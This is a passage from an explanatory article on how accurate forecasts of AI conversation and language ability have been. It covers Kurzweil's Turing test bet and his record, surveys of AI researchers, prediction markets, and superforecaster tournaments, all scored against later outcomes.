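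It would be fair to Kurzweil to fail a machine that was too honest or too clever to pass, because he accepted a test of impersonation. Kapor's 2002 essay is about how hard it is to impersonate a person, as the same Manifold commenter pointed out. In the 2025 interview, Kurzweil agreed that a machine would have to "dumb itself down", because someone who compared two books in 40 seconds would obviously be a computer.

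Kurzweil could also win the bet but be wrong about what passing the test proves. He argued in 2002 that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. That would happen if a model passed in 2029 with a good persona but still lacked some ordinary human abilities.

### How Kurzweil's dates have done

Kurzweil's first forecast was much less precise. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. That range contains every pass so far in a well-run timed test, but its midpoint, 2045, is about twenty years too late. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he settled on 2029. That date is four years too late for the five-minute, three-party test that GPT-4.5 passed, and three years too late for the fifteen-minute test. The forecast is still open by his own two-hour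 standard.

Most forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early, so an error of three or four years is small by comparison. Kurzweil also disagreed with other experts at the time. He recalls that several hundred of them met at Stanford around 2000 to examine his prediction, and that their consensus was that it would take a hundred years to come true.

Kurzweil could have gotten one date right by luck, but he has published many others. Volunteers have graded two sets of predictions from his 1999 book. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements about 2009 for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), and a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, made a separate assessment. In 2020, another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019.

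| Grader | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

Kurzweil gives himself much higher marks. He has counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, and in another count 127 of 147, which is the 86% he still quoted in 2025. Part of the gap comes from how the graders divided up the text. For example, Armstrong's volunteers graded the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys separately from the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, though the second took no foresight. Kurzweil also allowed himself a year's leeway. Neither comes close to explaining a gap of more than 40 percentage points. Armstrong concluded that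 Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

These totals are weak evidence about the bet, because most of the predictions are unrelated to conversation. The only five statements about 2019 that every volunteer called false were about virtual reality and lifelike communication at a distance.

Kurzweil's predictions about language did better, but not all of them came true on time. He expected that in 2009 people would dictate most text and commonly use telephones that translated as they spoke, but neither had happened by then. For 2019, he expected people to talk with computers in ordinary language, wear glasses that captioned speech, and use translation software in conversation. In 2020 a reader commenting on Armstrong's results noted that several of these abilities had arrived only in the previous few years, just in time. The reader doubted that anyone could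 have predicted them in 1999 by extending the methods of the day. The reader also thought Kurzweil's forecasts about software were generally much better than those about hardware and biology.

Kurzweil was less successful at predicting how people would use the technology. According to the forum post *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, he thought most interaction with computers would be through gestures and two-way spoken conversation. Swiping a touchscreen could generously count as a gesture, but few people did most of their computing by voice in 2019. He also said people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities". That was arguably true, since companion chatbots already had devoted users, but "beginning" is so vague that a handful of users would make the prediction true.

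Translating telephones came roughly ten years later than Kurzweil predicted, but machines passed short Turing tests three or four years earlier. His language forecasts therefore show no consistent bias that we could use to correct his date for the two-hour test.

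## How accurate were surveys of AI researchers?

A survey records what many forecasters expected, so its accuracy depends less on one person's luck than Kurzweil's record does. The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2016, was fairly accurate about language. For the tasks that machines have clearly mastered since, its median dates were within about four years of the actual ones. Researchers answered the same questions in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and their dates for those tasks were two to ten years too late.

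### Polls about conversation itself

Most surveys ask about human-level intelligence in general or about narrow tasks, but at least two asked about conversation directly. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and published the results in 2011 as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* One milestone they asked about was passing the Turing test. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

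The middle date was 15 years later than GPT-4.5's success in March 2025. The respondents' range included 2025, so they were not obviously overconfident, although a 55-year range was likely to include the right date. Their forecast for conversation was too late even though people who work on general intelligence tend to expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. If the standard is a two-hour interview, the forecast cannot be judged yet.

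The Pew Research Center asked the American public a similar question in 2010, and 81% of respondents said that computers would definitely or probably be able to converse like humans by 2050. That majority looks right, with more than twenty years still to go. But the poll does not show whether the public expected this too early or too late, because someone who expected talking computers in 2012 would have given the same answer as someone who expected them in 2049.

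### The language tasks in the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 invited, 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The survey covered 32 tasks, but each respondent saw only a few, so each date comes from a few dozen people.

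None of the tasks was a Turing test. The closest was telephone banking, in which a machine has to serve customers as well as human operators do without annoying them more. Three tasks were about answering questions:

- simple facts, such as which substance makes oleander poisonous
- open-ended facts, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave is on
- questions with no definite answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor

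The first two tasks required the machine to beat an expert who had internet access. Another was to write a high-school history essay that would get high marks and pass a plagiarism detector. For translation, the standard was a person fluent in both languages but with no training as a translator.

The survey has two sets of median dates, which people often confuse. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would be until machines could do each task, and the other half gave the probability that machines could do it within set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both groups. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses only the answers in years, compares them with the answers to the 2022 survey, and judges when machines first did each task. The 2019 dates in the table come from Zhang and colleagues,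 who asked a new group of researchers about some of the tasks, and these dates also use only the answers in years.

| Task | 2016, both groups | 2016, answers in years | 2019 | 2022 | First done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking | 2024 | 2022 | 2027 | 2027 | Disputed |
| Simple factual questions | 2023 | 2021 | Not asked | 2026 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | Not asked | 2027 | 2022 |
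| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | Not asked | 2032 | 2022 |
| School essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2029 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translation | 2024 | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | Disputed |

The 2019 essay date isn't quite comparable with the others, because Zhang and colleagues asked about a ten-page college essay. They also asked when a laboratory would achieve each task and make it public, which is a stricter standard than feasibility. Even so, the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys. But among people who answered both surveys, those who gave their answers in years expected longer waits the second time, though the stricter wording could explain that.

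Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' predicted dates for all six language tasks moved further into the future, by about four years on average, even though machines were getting much better at language. In 2020, for example, OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model that could write passable prose.

The next survey, in October 2023, came after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received 2,778 responses and asked again about all 32 tasks, including those machines had already done. The expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The average change was one year earlier, and because a year had passed, the average expected wait fell by about two years. Respondents placed only a few tasks more than ten years away, and none of those was a language task.

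In the 2023 survey, about 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. The others, almost a fifth, gave this no better than even odds, even though GPT-4 had been available for seven months.

### Can a machine do a bank operator's job?

Telephone banking is the hardest of these tasks to judge, because the machine has to carry out one-off jobs, such as ordering a replacement card, as well as understand callers who are confused or annoyed.

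Banks' experience suggests that machines had not fully replaced their telephone staff by 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but in August 2025 it abandoned the plan and admitted that the jobs were still needed. This shows only what one bank's product could do, while the 2016 question was about what a leading laboratory could build within a year if it tried. A bank has reasons to be slower, such as regulation and the risk of fraud.

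Current models can hold a spoken conversation and operate other software, so a leading laboratory could probably build a system that meets the 2016 survey's description, which required the task to be feasible. The 2019 survey required a machine to have achieved the task, and as of late 2026 nobody has shown this. No bank appears to have published a comparison with human operators that measures both the quality of the service and how much it annoys customers.

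If the task became feasible in 2025, the 2016 survey's date was one year too early based on both groups and three years too early based on the answers given in years. The 2019 and 2022 surveys both gave 2027, which could still prove correct by the stricter 2019 standard.

### Fewer milestones than expected, or more?

Two attempts to score the 2016 survey reached different totals. Zhang and colleagues used the 2016 forecasts to calculate the probability that AI would achieve each task by 1 January 2022. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which AI achieved or failed each task according to its probability. The simulations averaged 3.92 achieved tasks, and 95% of them gave between one and seven. By their count, AI had actually achieved two, beating top poker players and beating the human benchmark on Atari games. The shortfall was too small to be statistically significant.

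Neither success involved language. But Zhang and colleagues warned that recent language models might already be able to answer factual questions or write the essay, since nobody had tested them on those tasks. ChatGPT's release later in 2022 suggests the warning was justified.

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, counted many more successes a year later. He also used the forecasts for about the start of 2022, but checked them against what laboratories had shown publicly by February 2023. He chose the later date because the survey's definition of "feasible" gives a laboratory a year to build the system. He expected about nine of the 32 tasks to have been achieved and found that ten had.

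The extra year made a large difference because it included the release of ChatGPT. Levermore (2023) also scored more tasks and used only the answers in years, which tend to give earlier dates. He reached different verdicts on some tasks, such as the Atari task, which he did not count as achieved. He was 90% confident that the true number of achieved tasks was between 7 and 15, which shows how much the verdicts depended on judgement.

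### Where the 0.19 and the 0.21 come from

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which was 0.19 in the first version and a slightly worse 0.21 after correction.

Two days after publication, he corrected the score because he had changed his mind about two tasks. He no longer counted a victory over the best players of the video game *StarCraft* as achieved. This didn't change the score, because the forecast was 50% and the squared gap is 0.25 either way. He also decided that ChatGPT could explain a machine's moves in a game clearly enough for a layperson. The forecast for that task was 10%, so its squared gap rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, that increase adds 0.025 to the score, which is the whole correction.

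Levermore's verdict on the school essay could have changed the score just as much. He marked it as not achieved, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had met the standard, but kept the published score because Bing came too late for his deadline. Counting the essay as achieved would raise the score to 0.24, almost as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

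Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which matches the nine successes that Levermore expected, would have scored 0.22, close to the researchers' 0.21. The researchers' opinions about which tasks were easier therefore improved the score very little.

Levermore rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which he suspected was unfair to them. For example, if they gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he used 10% for the chance within five and a half years. Drawing a straight line between the stated probabilities instead gives an overall score of 0.22, so the rounding did not hurt their score.

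For the six language tasks, his probabilities and verdicts give a score of 0.32, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers had given two of the question-answering tasks only about a 10% chance, and ChatGPT could do both. Counting the essay task as achieved too would worsen the score to 0.45. However, the six outcomes were linked because they depended on when a system like ChatGPT appeared. If none had appeared until March 2023, the same forecasts would have scored 0.05, which looks excellent.

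### Testing for a general bias

To test whether the researchers as a group had been too early or too late, Levermore multiplied all their waiting times by 1.5, so that a six-year wait became nine years, and scored the forecasts again. He then divided the original times by 1.5, so that six years became four, and rescored them. The longer waits should have scored better if the researchers had generally been too optimistic, and the shorter ones if they had been too pessimistic.

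| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Waits 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Waits 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Waits divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Waits divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |

Both changes made the score worse, so Levermore concluded that the forecasts had been about right overall. He also shuffled the dates at random among the tasks, which gave a worse score of 0.31. This suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, though their forecasts scored hardly better than giving every task the same chance.

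A single factor for all 32 tasks doesn't show errors that cancel out. Levermore noticed that progress had been faster than expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics. The overall balance would have misled someone who wanted a forecast about conversation, since most of the tasks were unrelated to conversation.

In a 2016 survey, the AI researchers who answered in years gave a median date of 2066 for AI routinely proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. AI models proved well-known open conjectures in 2026. The task also included coming up with the theorems, so it may not be complete, but the forecast now looks decades too late.

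### Was the 2016 success luck?

At first, Alexander was even more impressed than Levermore by the 2016 survey. By his count, machines had reached six milestones before the median date, and another six were late or overdue. Only one result fell outside the range between the 10% and 90% dates. The researchers had been 90% sure that a machine would beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and none had.

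The 2022 survey changed Alexander's mind. It used the same questions as the earlier survey and drew on authors from the same two conferences. By the time Alexander graded the answers in 2023, AI had accomplished nine of the tasks, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

Machines had already done some of these tasks when the survey went out. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Machines had written simple sorting programs in Python by 2021, but the median forecast for that was 2025. Respondents might have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something machines could already do, and so read the questions as harder than they were.

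Alexander answered this objection with the tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed, since the researchers' answers about those were real forecasts. He and two other judges decided that ChatGPT had met five new milestones, which the researchers' median forecasts had put four to ten years away. The tasks that researchers expected first were also barely more likely than the others to come first, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

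One part of this comparison is unfair to the 2022 respondents. All their median dates were 2024 or later, so by 2023 a forecast could have proved too late but not too early. The nine-to-zero score was therefore partly inevitable. The low probabilities are better evidence against them. If 32 tasks each have less than a 10% chance of happening, about three at most should happen on average, and at least eight did. Five of these arrived with ChatGPT, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones, but that doesn't excuse the mistakes about tasks that machines had already done.

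Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. For example, they might always say about six years for a task that seems hard but possible. They would then predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI first did the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast would look much better than the 2022 one, though both came from the same reasoning.

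Comparing the two surveys tests this theory. If researchers had a real date in mind, it should have stayed about the same between 2016 and 2022, unless they learned something new. If they always gave the same wait, the date should have become six years later. Across all 32 tasks, the median change was three years, halfway between those two outcomes. For the six language tasks it was four and a half years, which fits the theory better. In both 2016 and 2022, researchers expected to wait ten years for good answers to questions with no definite answer.

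Other explanations are possible. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, and random differences between small groups could move a median by a few years. Researchers may also have become stricter about what counts as a good answer after seeing language models make confident mistakes.

It is also hard to call the first survey a success and the second a failure, because both results depend heavily on when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT accounts for four of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved, and for five of the nine that surprised the 2022 respondents. If it had come out two years later, the 2022 forecasts would have looked much better, while the 2016 respondents would have seemed too optimistic about simple factual questions. Alexander's argument shows that researchers in 2022 were poor judges of what machines could already do or were about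 to do. It doesn't prove that the 2016 group was merely lucky, but it does mean that the 2016 survey's success gives little reason to trust the next one.

### Years or probabilities?

Researchers' answers also varied with the wording of the question, in 2023 as in 2019, which is another reason for caution. People with settled opinions would give matching answers whether asked for years or for probabilities. In 2023, those who answered in years gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they average the two.

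The same thing happened with the language tasks in 2016. The first column of the table shows the chance of success within ten years, estimated from the answers given in years, with linear interpolation between the stated probabilities where necessary. The second column gives the median answer from respondents who were asked for that chance directly.

| Task | Ten-year chance, from answers in years | Ten-year chance, stated directly |
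|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking | 90% | 40% |
| School essay | About 65% | 25% |
| Translation | About 65% | 50% |
| Transcribing speech in a noisy place | 50% | 70% |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 50% |

The effect is large for telephone banking and the essay but reversed for transcription. When Levermore checked ten tasks, the probability version produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. In the 2019 survey, the effect was reversed for the college essay. Respondents who answered in years expected a 50% probability after ten years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 50% within five years. Fewer than 20 people answered each version, so chance probably explains some of these differences.

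Forecasts also depended on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than human workers at every task, and others when machines would be better and cheaper in every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the average forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away.

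Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them with respondents to a 2010 poll, more of whom supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. Many of the researchers worked on narrow problems, such as computer vision, and may never have thought about when a machine would write a history essay.

The wording also affects how accurate the forecasts appear. Alexander praised the 2016 respondents for predicting the school essay in exactly the right year, 2023, but that date comes from the 20 people who answered in years. The 22 who answered in probabilities gave a 50% chance only at twenty years, or 2036. Machines could write the essay by the ten-year deadline in mid-2026, so the first group's ten-year forecast gets a Brier score of 0.12 and the second group's 0.56.

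Which group forecast telephone banking better depends on whether the task was feasible by mid-2026, which is disputed. If it was, the people who answered in years did better, scoring 0.01 against 0.36 for those who gave probabilities. If it wasn't, the people who gave probabilities did better, scoring 0.16 against 0.81.

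## How accurate were forecasting platforms, markets and superforecasters?

Unlike most surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms and tournaments score forecasts, reward accuracy and let people revise their answers. But their main questions about human-like conversation are still open, and the few conversational questions that have closed were small or badly defined. The best evidence from resolved questions comes from a 2022 tournament, in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for their outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) underestimated how fast language models would improve.

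### How each method produces a number

On Metaculus, users give a probability for a yes-or-no question or spread probability over possible dates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the site's community prediction as a "wisdom of crowds" combination of everyone's forecasts. This prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Users earn points for accuracy and don't bet money.

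Manifold is a play-money prediction market. A YES share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read its price as a probability. If the price is 0.55 and a trader thinks the chance is 70%, she expects to gain 0.15 on each share, and her buying pushes the price up. Traders who bet more therefore have more influence on the price.

A tournament asks fixed groups of people the same questions over a set period, and the organisers usually report each group's median forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that some people and methods substantially beat the baselines between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

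Pooled forecasts do well on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported in October 2026 on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good overall record therefore doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about AI.

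### Three open questions on Metaculus

Barnett opened the Metaculus question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet on 3 May 2020. A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), has a date as its answer and doesn't depend on anyone organising the bet. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to identify the machine and the hidden humans do their best to prove they are human. One trader on Manifold took a high-quality test to mean one with AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the hidden humans, and interviews lasting hours.

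*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* is the third question, set by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020). A single system has to meet four conditions, including learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and reliably passing a Turing test as hard as the one for the Loebner silver medal.

The table shows how the three forecasts moved. The dates are medians.

| When | Machine passes under the bet's rules before 2030 | Long, informed, adversarial test | Weakly general AI |
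|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | – | – | 2028 |
| By 2024 | About 88% | July 2028 | – |
| August 2025 | – | 10 March 2029 | – |
| September 2025 | 85% | 11 April 2029 | – |
| October 2025 | 85% | 10 May 2029 | 17 October 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | – | – | 3 September 2027 |

Nobody can say yet whether 85% was too high, so these forecasts can be judged only by how they changed. GPT-4.5's success in March 2025 evidently did not make Metaculus users more confident about the bet. That may be reasonable, since passing a five-minute test is limited evidence that AI could pass a two-hour interview, and each month without a test leaves less time before the deadline. One trader on Manifold called the result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. Another, who had taken part in the experiment, was unimpressed by the judges and pointed out that anyone who mistakes the machine for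 the human more than half the time would do better by choosing at random.

The median date for the long test moved two months later between August and October 2025, so the expected wait stayed at just over three and a half years. This resembles the habit Alexander suspected in surveyed researchers of picking a wait that sounds reasonable whenever someone asks. But two months is too short to establish a habit, and a median date should move slightly later when time passes and nothing happens.

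The forecast for weakly general AI moved much more. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that the forecast's median had come six years closer that year. The median later reached 18 October 2025, the date quoted when the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. By October 2025 it had moved later by two years. The latest figure on Metaculus, from mid-2026, is 3 September 2027, with half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

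Some of the earlier dates have passed, so the forecasts can be partly checked. A median of 18 October 2025 means a 50% chance that the event would happen by then. It didn't, so the forecast scores 0.25. In May 2023 the community also gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024. None did, so that forecast scores 0.06.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from that month, argued that even 25% was hard to justify. It called the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which people actively look for weak points. In the 2018 final, four judges each questioned four programs and four people, in pairs, for 25 minutes a round. To win silver, a program had to fool half of the judges. The post pointed out that even a perfect imitator could fail by chance. If every judge were guessing, a program would fool at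 least two of the four only 69% of the time.

### Why were Manifold's odds lower?

In 2025, Manifold traders thought Kurzweil was only slightly more likely than not to win.

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Metaculus: a machine passes under the bet's rules before 2030 | 85% |
| Manifold: the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won | 60% |
| Manifold: a machine passes the bet's test by the end of 2029 | 52–58% |
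| Manifold: a copy of the Metaculus question | 55% |

Differences in wording could produce a gap. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves yes only if the foundation announces that he won, so no other Turing test counts. A trader who expects machines to be good enough by 2029 might still doubt that anyone will hold the session. But the market would also resolve yes if Kapor conceded and the foundation declared Kurzweil the winner. One trader thought a concession was the most likely way for any of these questions to resolve yes.

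But wording can't explain most of the gap. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists a market with the same title as the Metaculus question, priced at 55%. Much of the remaining 30 points must come from differences between the two platforms' users or in how the platforms combine their opinions.

The long wait for a payout probably lets a mistaken price persist. A trader who agreed with Metaculus could buy YES at 55 and expect an average payout of 85 after about four years, a return of roughly 11% a year. She might prefer to spend her play money on questions that close next week. But someone who thinks 55% is too high faces the same wait, so the wait doesn't explain why the price was low in the first place.

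Manifold's market on the foundation's announcement had attracted only 63 traders, and small markets can have inconsistent prices. When the price for the bet's test was 52%, another market gave a 56% chance that it would go above 80% by the end of 2026. If both figures were right, the price would have to average about 16% at the end of 2026 in the cases where it never reached 80%, a steep fall for a question with three years still to run.

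The Metaculus figure may have the opposite problem, too little activity. The number of people who had forecast on the bet rose only from 524 to 525 between September and October 2025. Regular users may have revised their forecasts in that time, but a median can also stay the same because people have stopped looking at the question.

Metaculus users also gave much lower odds for the stricter test. Their median of May 2029, with a 75% chance by October 2033, implies roughly a 54% chance by the end of 2029, which is 31 points below their figure for the bet and close to Manifold's. Some difference makes sense, because AI experts are harder to fool than the ordinary judges the bet's committee might choose. But the stricter test can take place at any time and doesn't need a committee, which should narrow the difference. Only 175 people answered the question about the stricter test, so the two groups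 of forecasters may also have had different views.

### Conversational questions that have closed

Only a few of these questions have closed, and their outcomes are of limited use. Five people forecast on Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and their median date was July 2031. The last contest had taken place in 2019, but the forecasters still gave a 10% chance that the medal would be awarded before 20 October 2021, less than a month after the question opened. Metaculus ruled the result "Ambiguous" and did not score the forecasts.

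Metaculus' question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew forecasts from 791 people, who together gave a 60% chance. By December 2024 the question had closed to new forecasts and was waiting for a ruling, and Metaculus does not appear to have published one since. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no.

Manifold has settled one question about spoken conversation. The Forbes columnist Rob Toews predicted that an AI system would pass a Turing test for speech in 2025, and traders at one point gave this a 76% chance. Manifold's market, *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, closed as NO on 15 December. The 76% forecast scores 0.58, much worse than a forecast of 50%. But the market had only 18 traders, and its rules made Toews's own verdict decisive, so traders had to guess how strictly he would judge his prediction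 as well as how well machines would talk.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views despite these incentives.

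By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
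| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results are scores on tests that don't involve conversation. QuALITY is the closest to one, because following a long conversation also requires reading comprehension, but its questions have fixed answers and nobody tries to expose the machine's weaknesses. The results are relevant to conversation only because better language models drove progress on both the tests and conversation.

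The averages are low, but even a well-calibrated forecaster would average only about 50% over many questions. If each percentage is the chance that the group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If the four results were independent, a well-calibrated group would average 9.7% or lower about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or lower about once in 25.

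However, the four results weren't independent. At the extreme, if one surprise produced them all, they would count as a single question, and the chances would rise to about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The actual chances lie between these figures and those for independent results. The superforecasters probably did expect too little progress, but bad luck could plausibly explain the experts' results.

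The two groups made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2022 survey of AI researchers also closed shortly before that release, so its late dates and the tournament's low probabilities partly reflect the same surprise. But there were earlier signs in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both experts and superforecasters in it systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

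Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Adjusting every technology forecast for excessive caution would have made these climate forecasts worse.

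### Superforecasters on the two-hour test

One of the tournament's open questions is when a single AI system will reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many expert fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. According to a post that the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, and their range began in 2029.

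On the same day, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 2028. Both questions require a Turing test and the same video game. The tournament's other conditions differ, and its two-hour test is longer than the Loebner final, but 32 years is still a very large gap. One team said its members disagreed because those with early dates looked at the impressive language models of the previous year or two, while those with later dates looked at about 75 years of AI research and its many over-optimistic predictions.

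It is too early to call either median wrong. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a system would meet all four conditions before 2035, so their forecast would look poor if one did. Passing the two-hour test alone would not settle the question.

The superforecasters also may not have held their long-range views firmly. In the tournament, they gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, and a 75% chance by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 42% by 2070. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of general intelligence by 2070. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and used a more demanding definition, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree. The definition may explain most of the drop, but the comparison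 shows how much a forecast can depend on the question.

### Did forecasters beat simple rules?

Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no knowledge of the subject. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, and the trend rule predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

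Superforecasters were no more accurate than experts working within their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the 3rd percentile. This suggests that the participants had skill, though not enough to beat the rules.

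Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. Pooling works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it helps less when most people err in the same direction, as they seem to have done on AI.

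The no-change rule would have been useless for the AI results in the table because it would have predicted no improvement, so its success across the tournament is a poor guide to forecasting AI. A later survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, allows a better comparison. In December 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 for the survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results, four of which are percentages.

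| Benchmark | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts missed by an average of about 10 percentage points, while the no-change rule would have missed by about 30. (For software and mathematics, the starting scores include o3, a model that OpenAI announced during the survey.) The comparison shows that judgement can beat the no-change rule when a field is moving fast. It doesn't contradict the 2022 result for individuals, because these were pooled forecasts made only a year ahead.

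The respondents had unusually high expectations of AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines sooner were no more accurate on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later. The group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

None of the questions were directly about conversation. The closest was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasive ability from "medium" to "high". Forecasters gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

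### Too sure, or too late?

In 2025 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini analysed AI forecasts made by readers of his website and found that the readers were overconfident. Overconfident forecasters don't necessarily underestimate progress, and their median can still be accurate if some guess too high and others too low. This finding is therefore compatible with the fairly accurate medians in the AI Digest survey.

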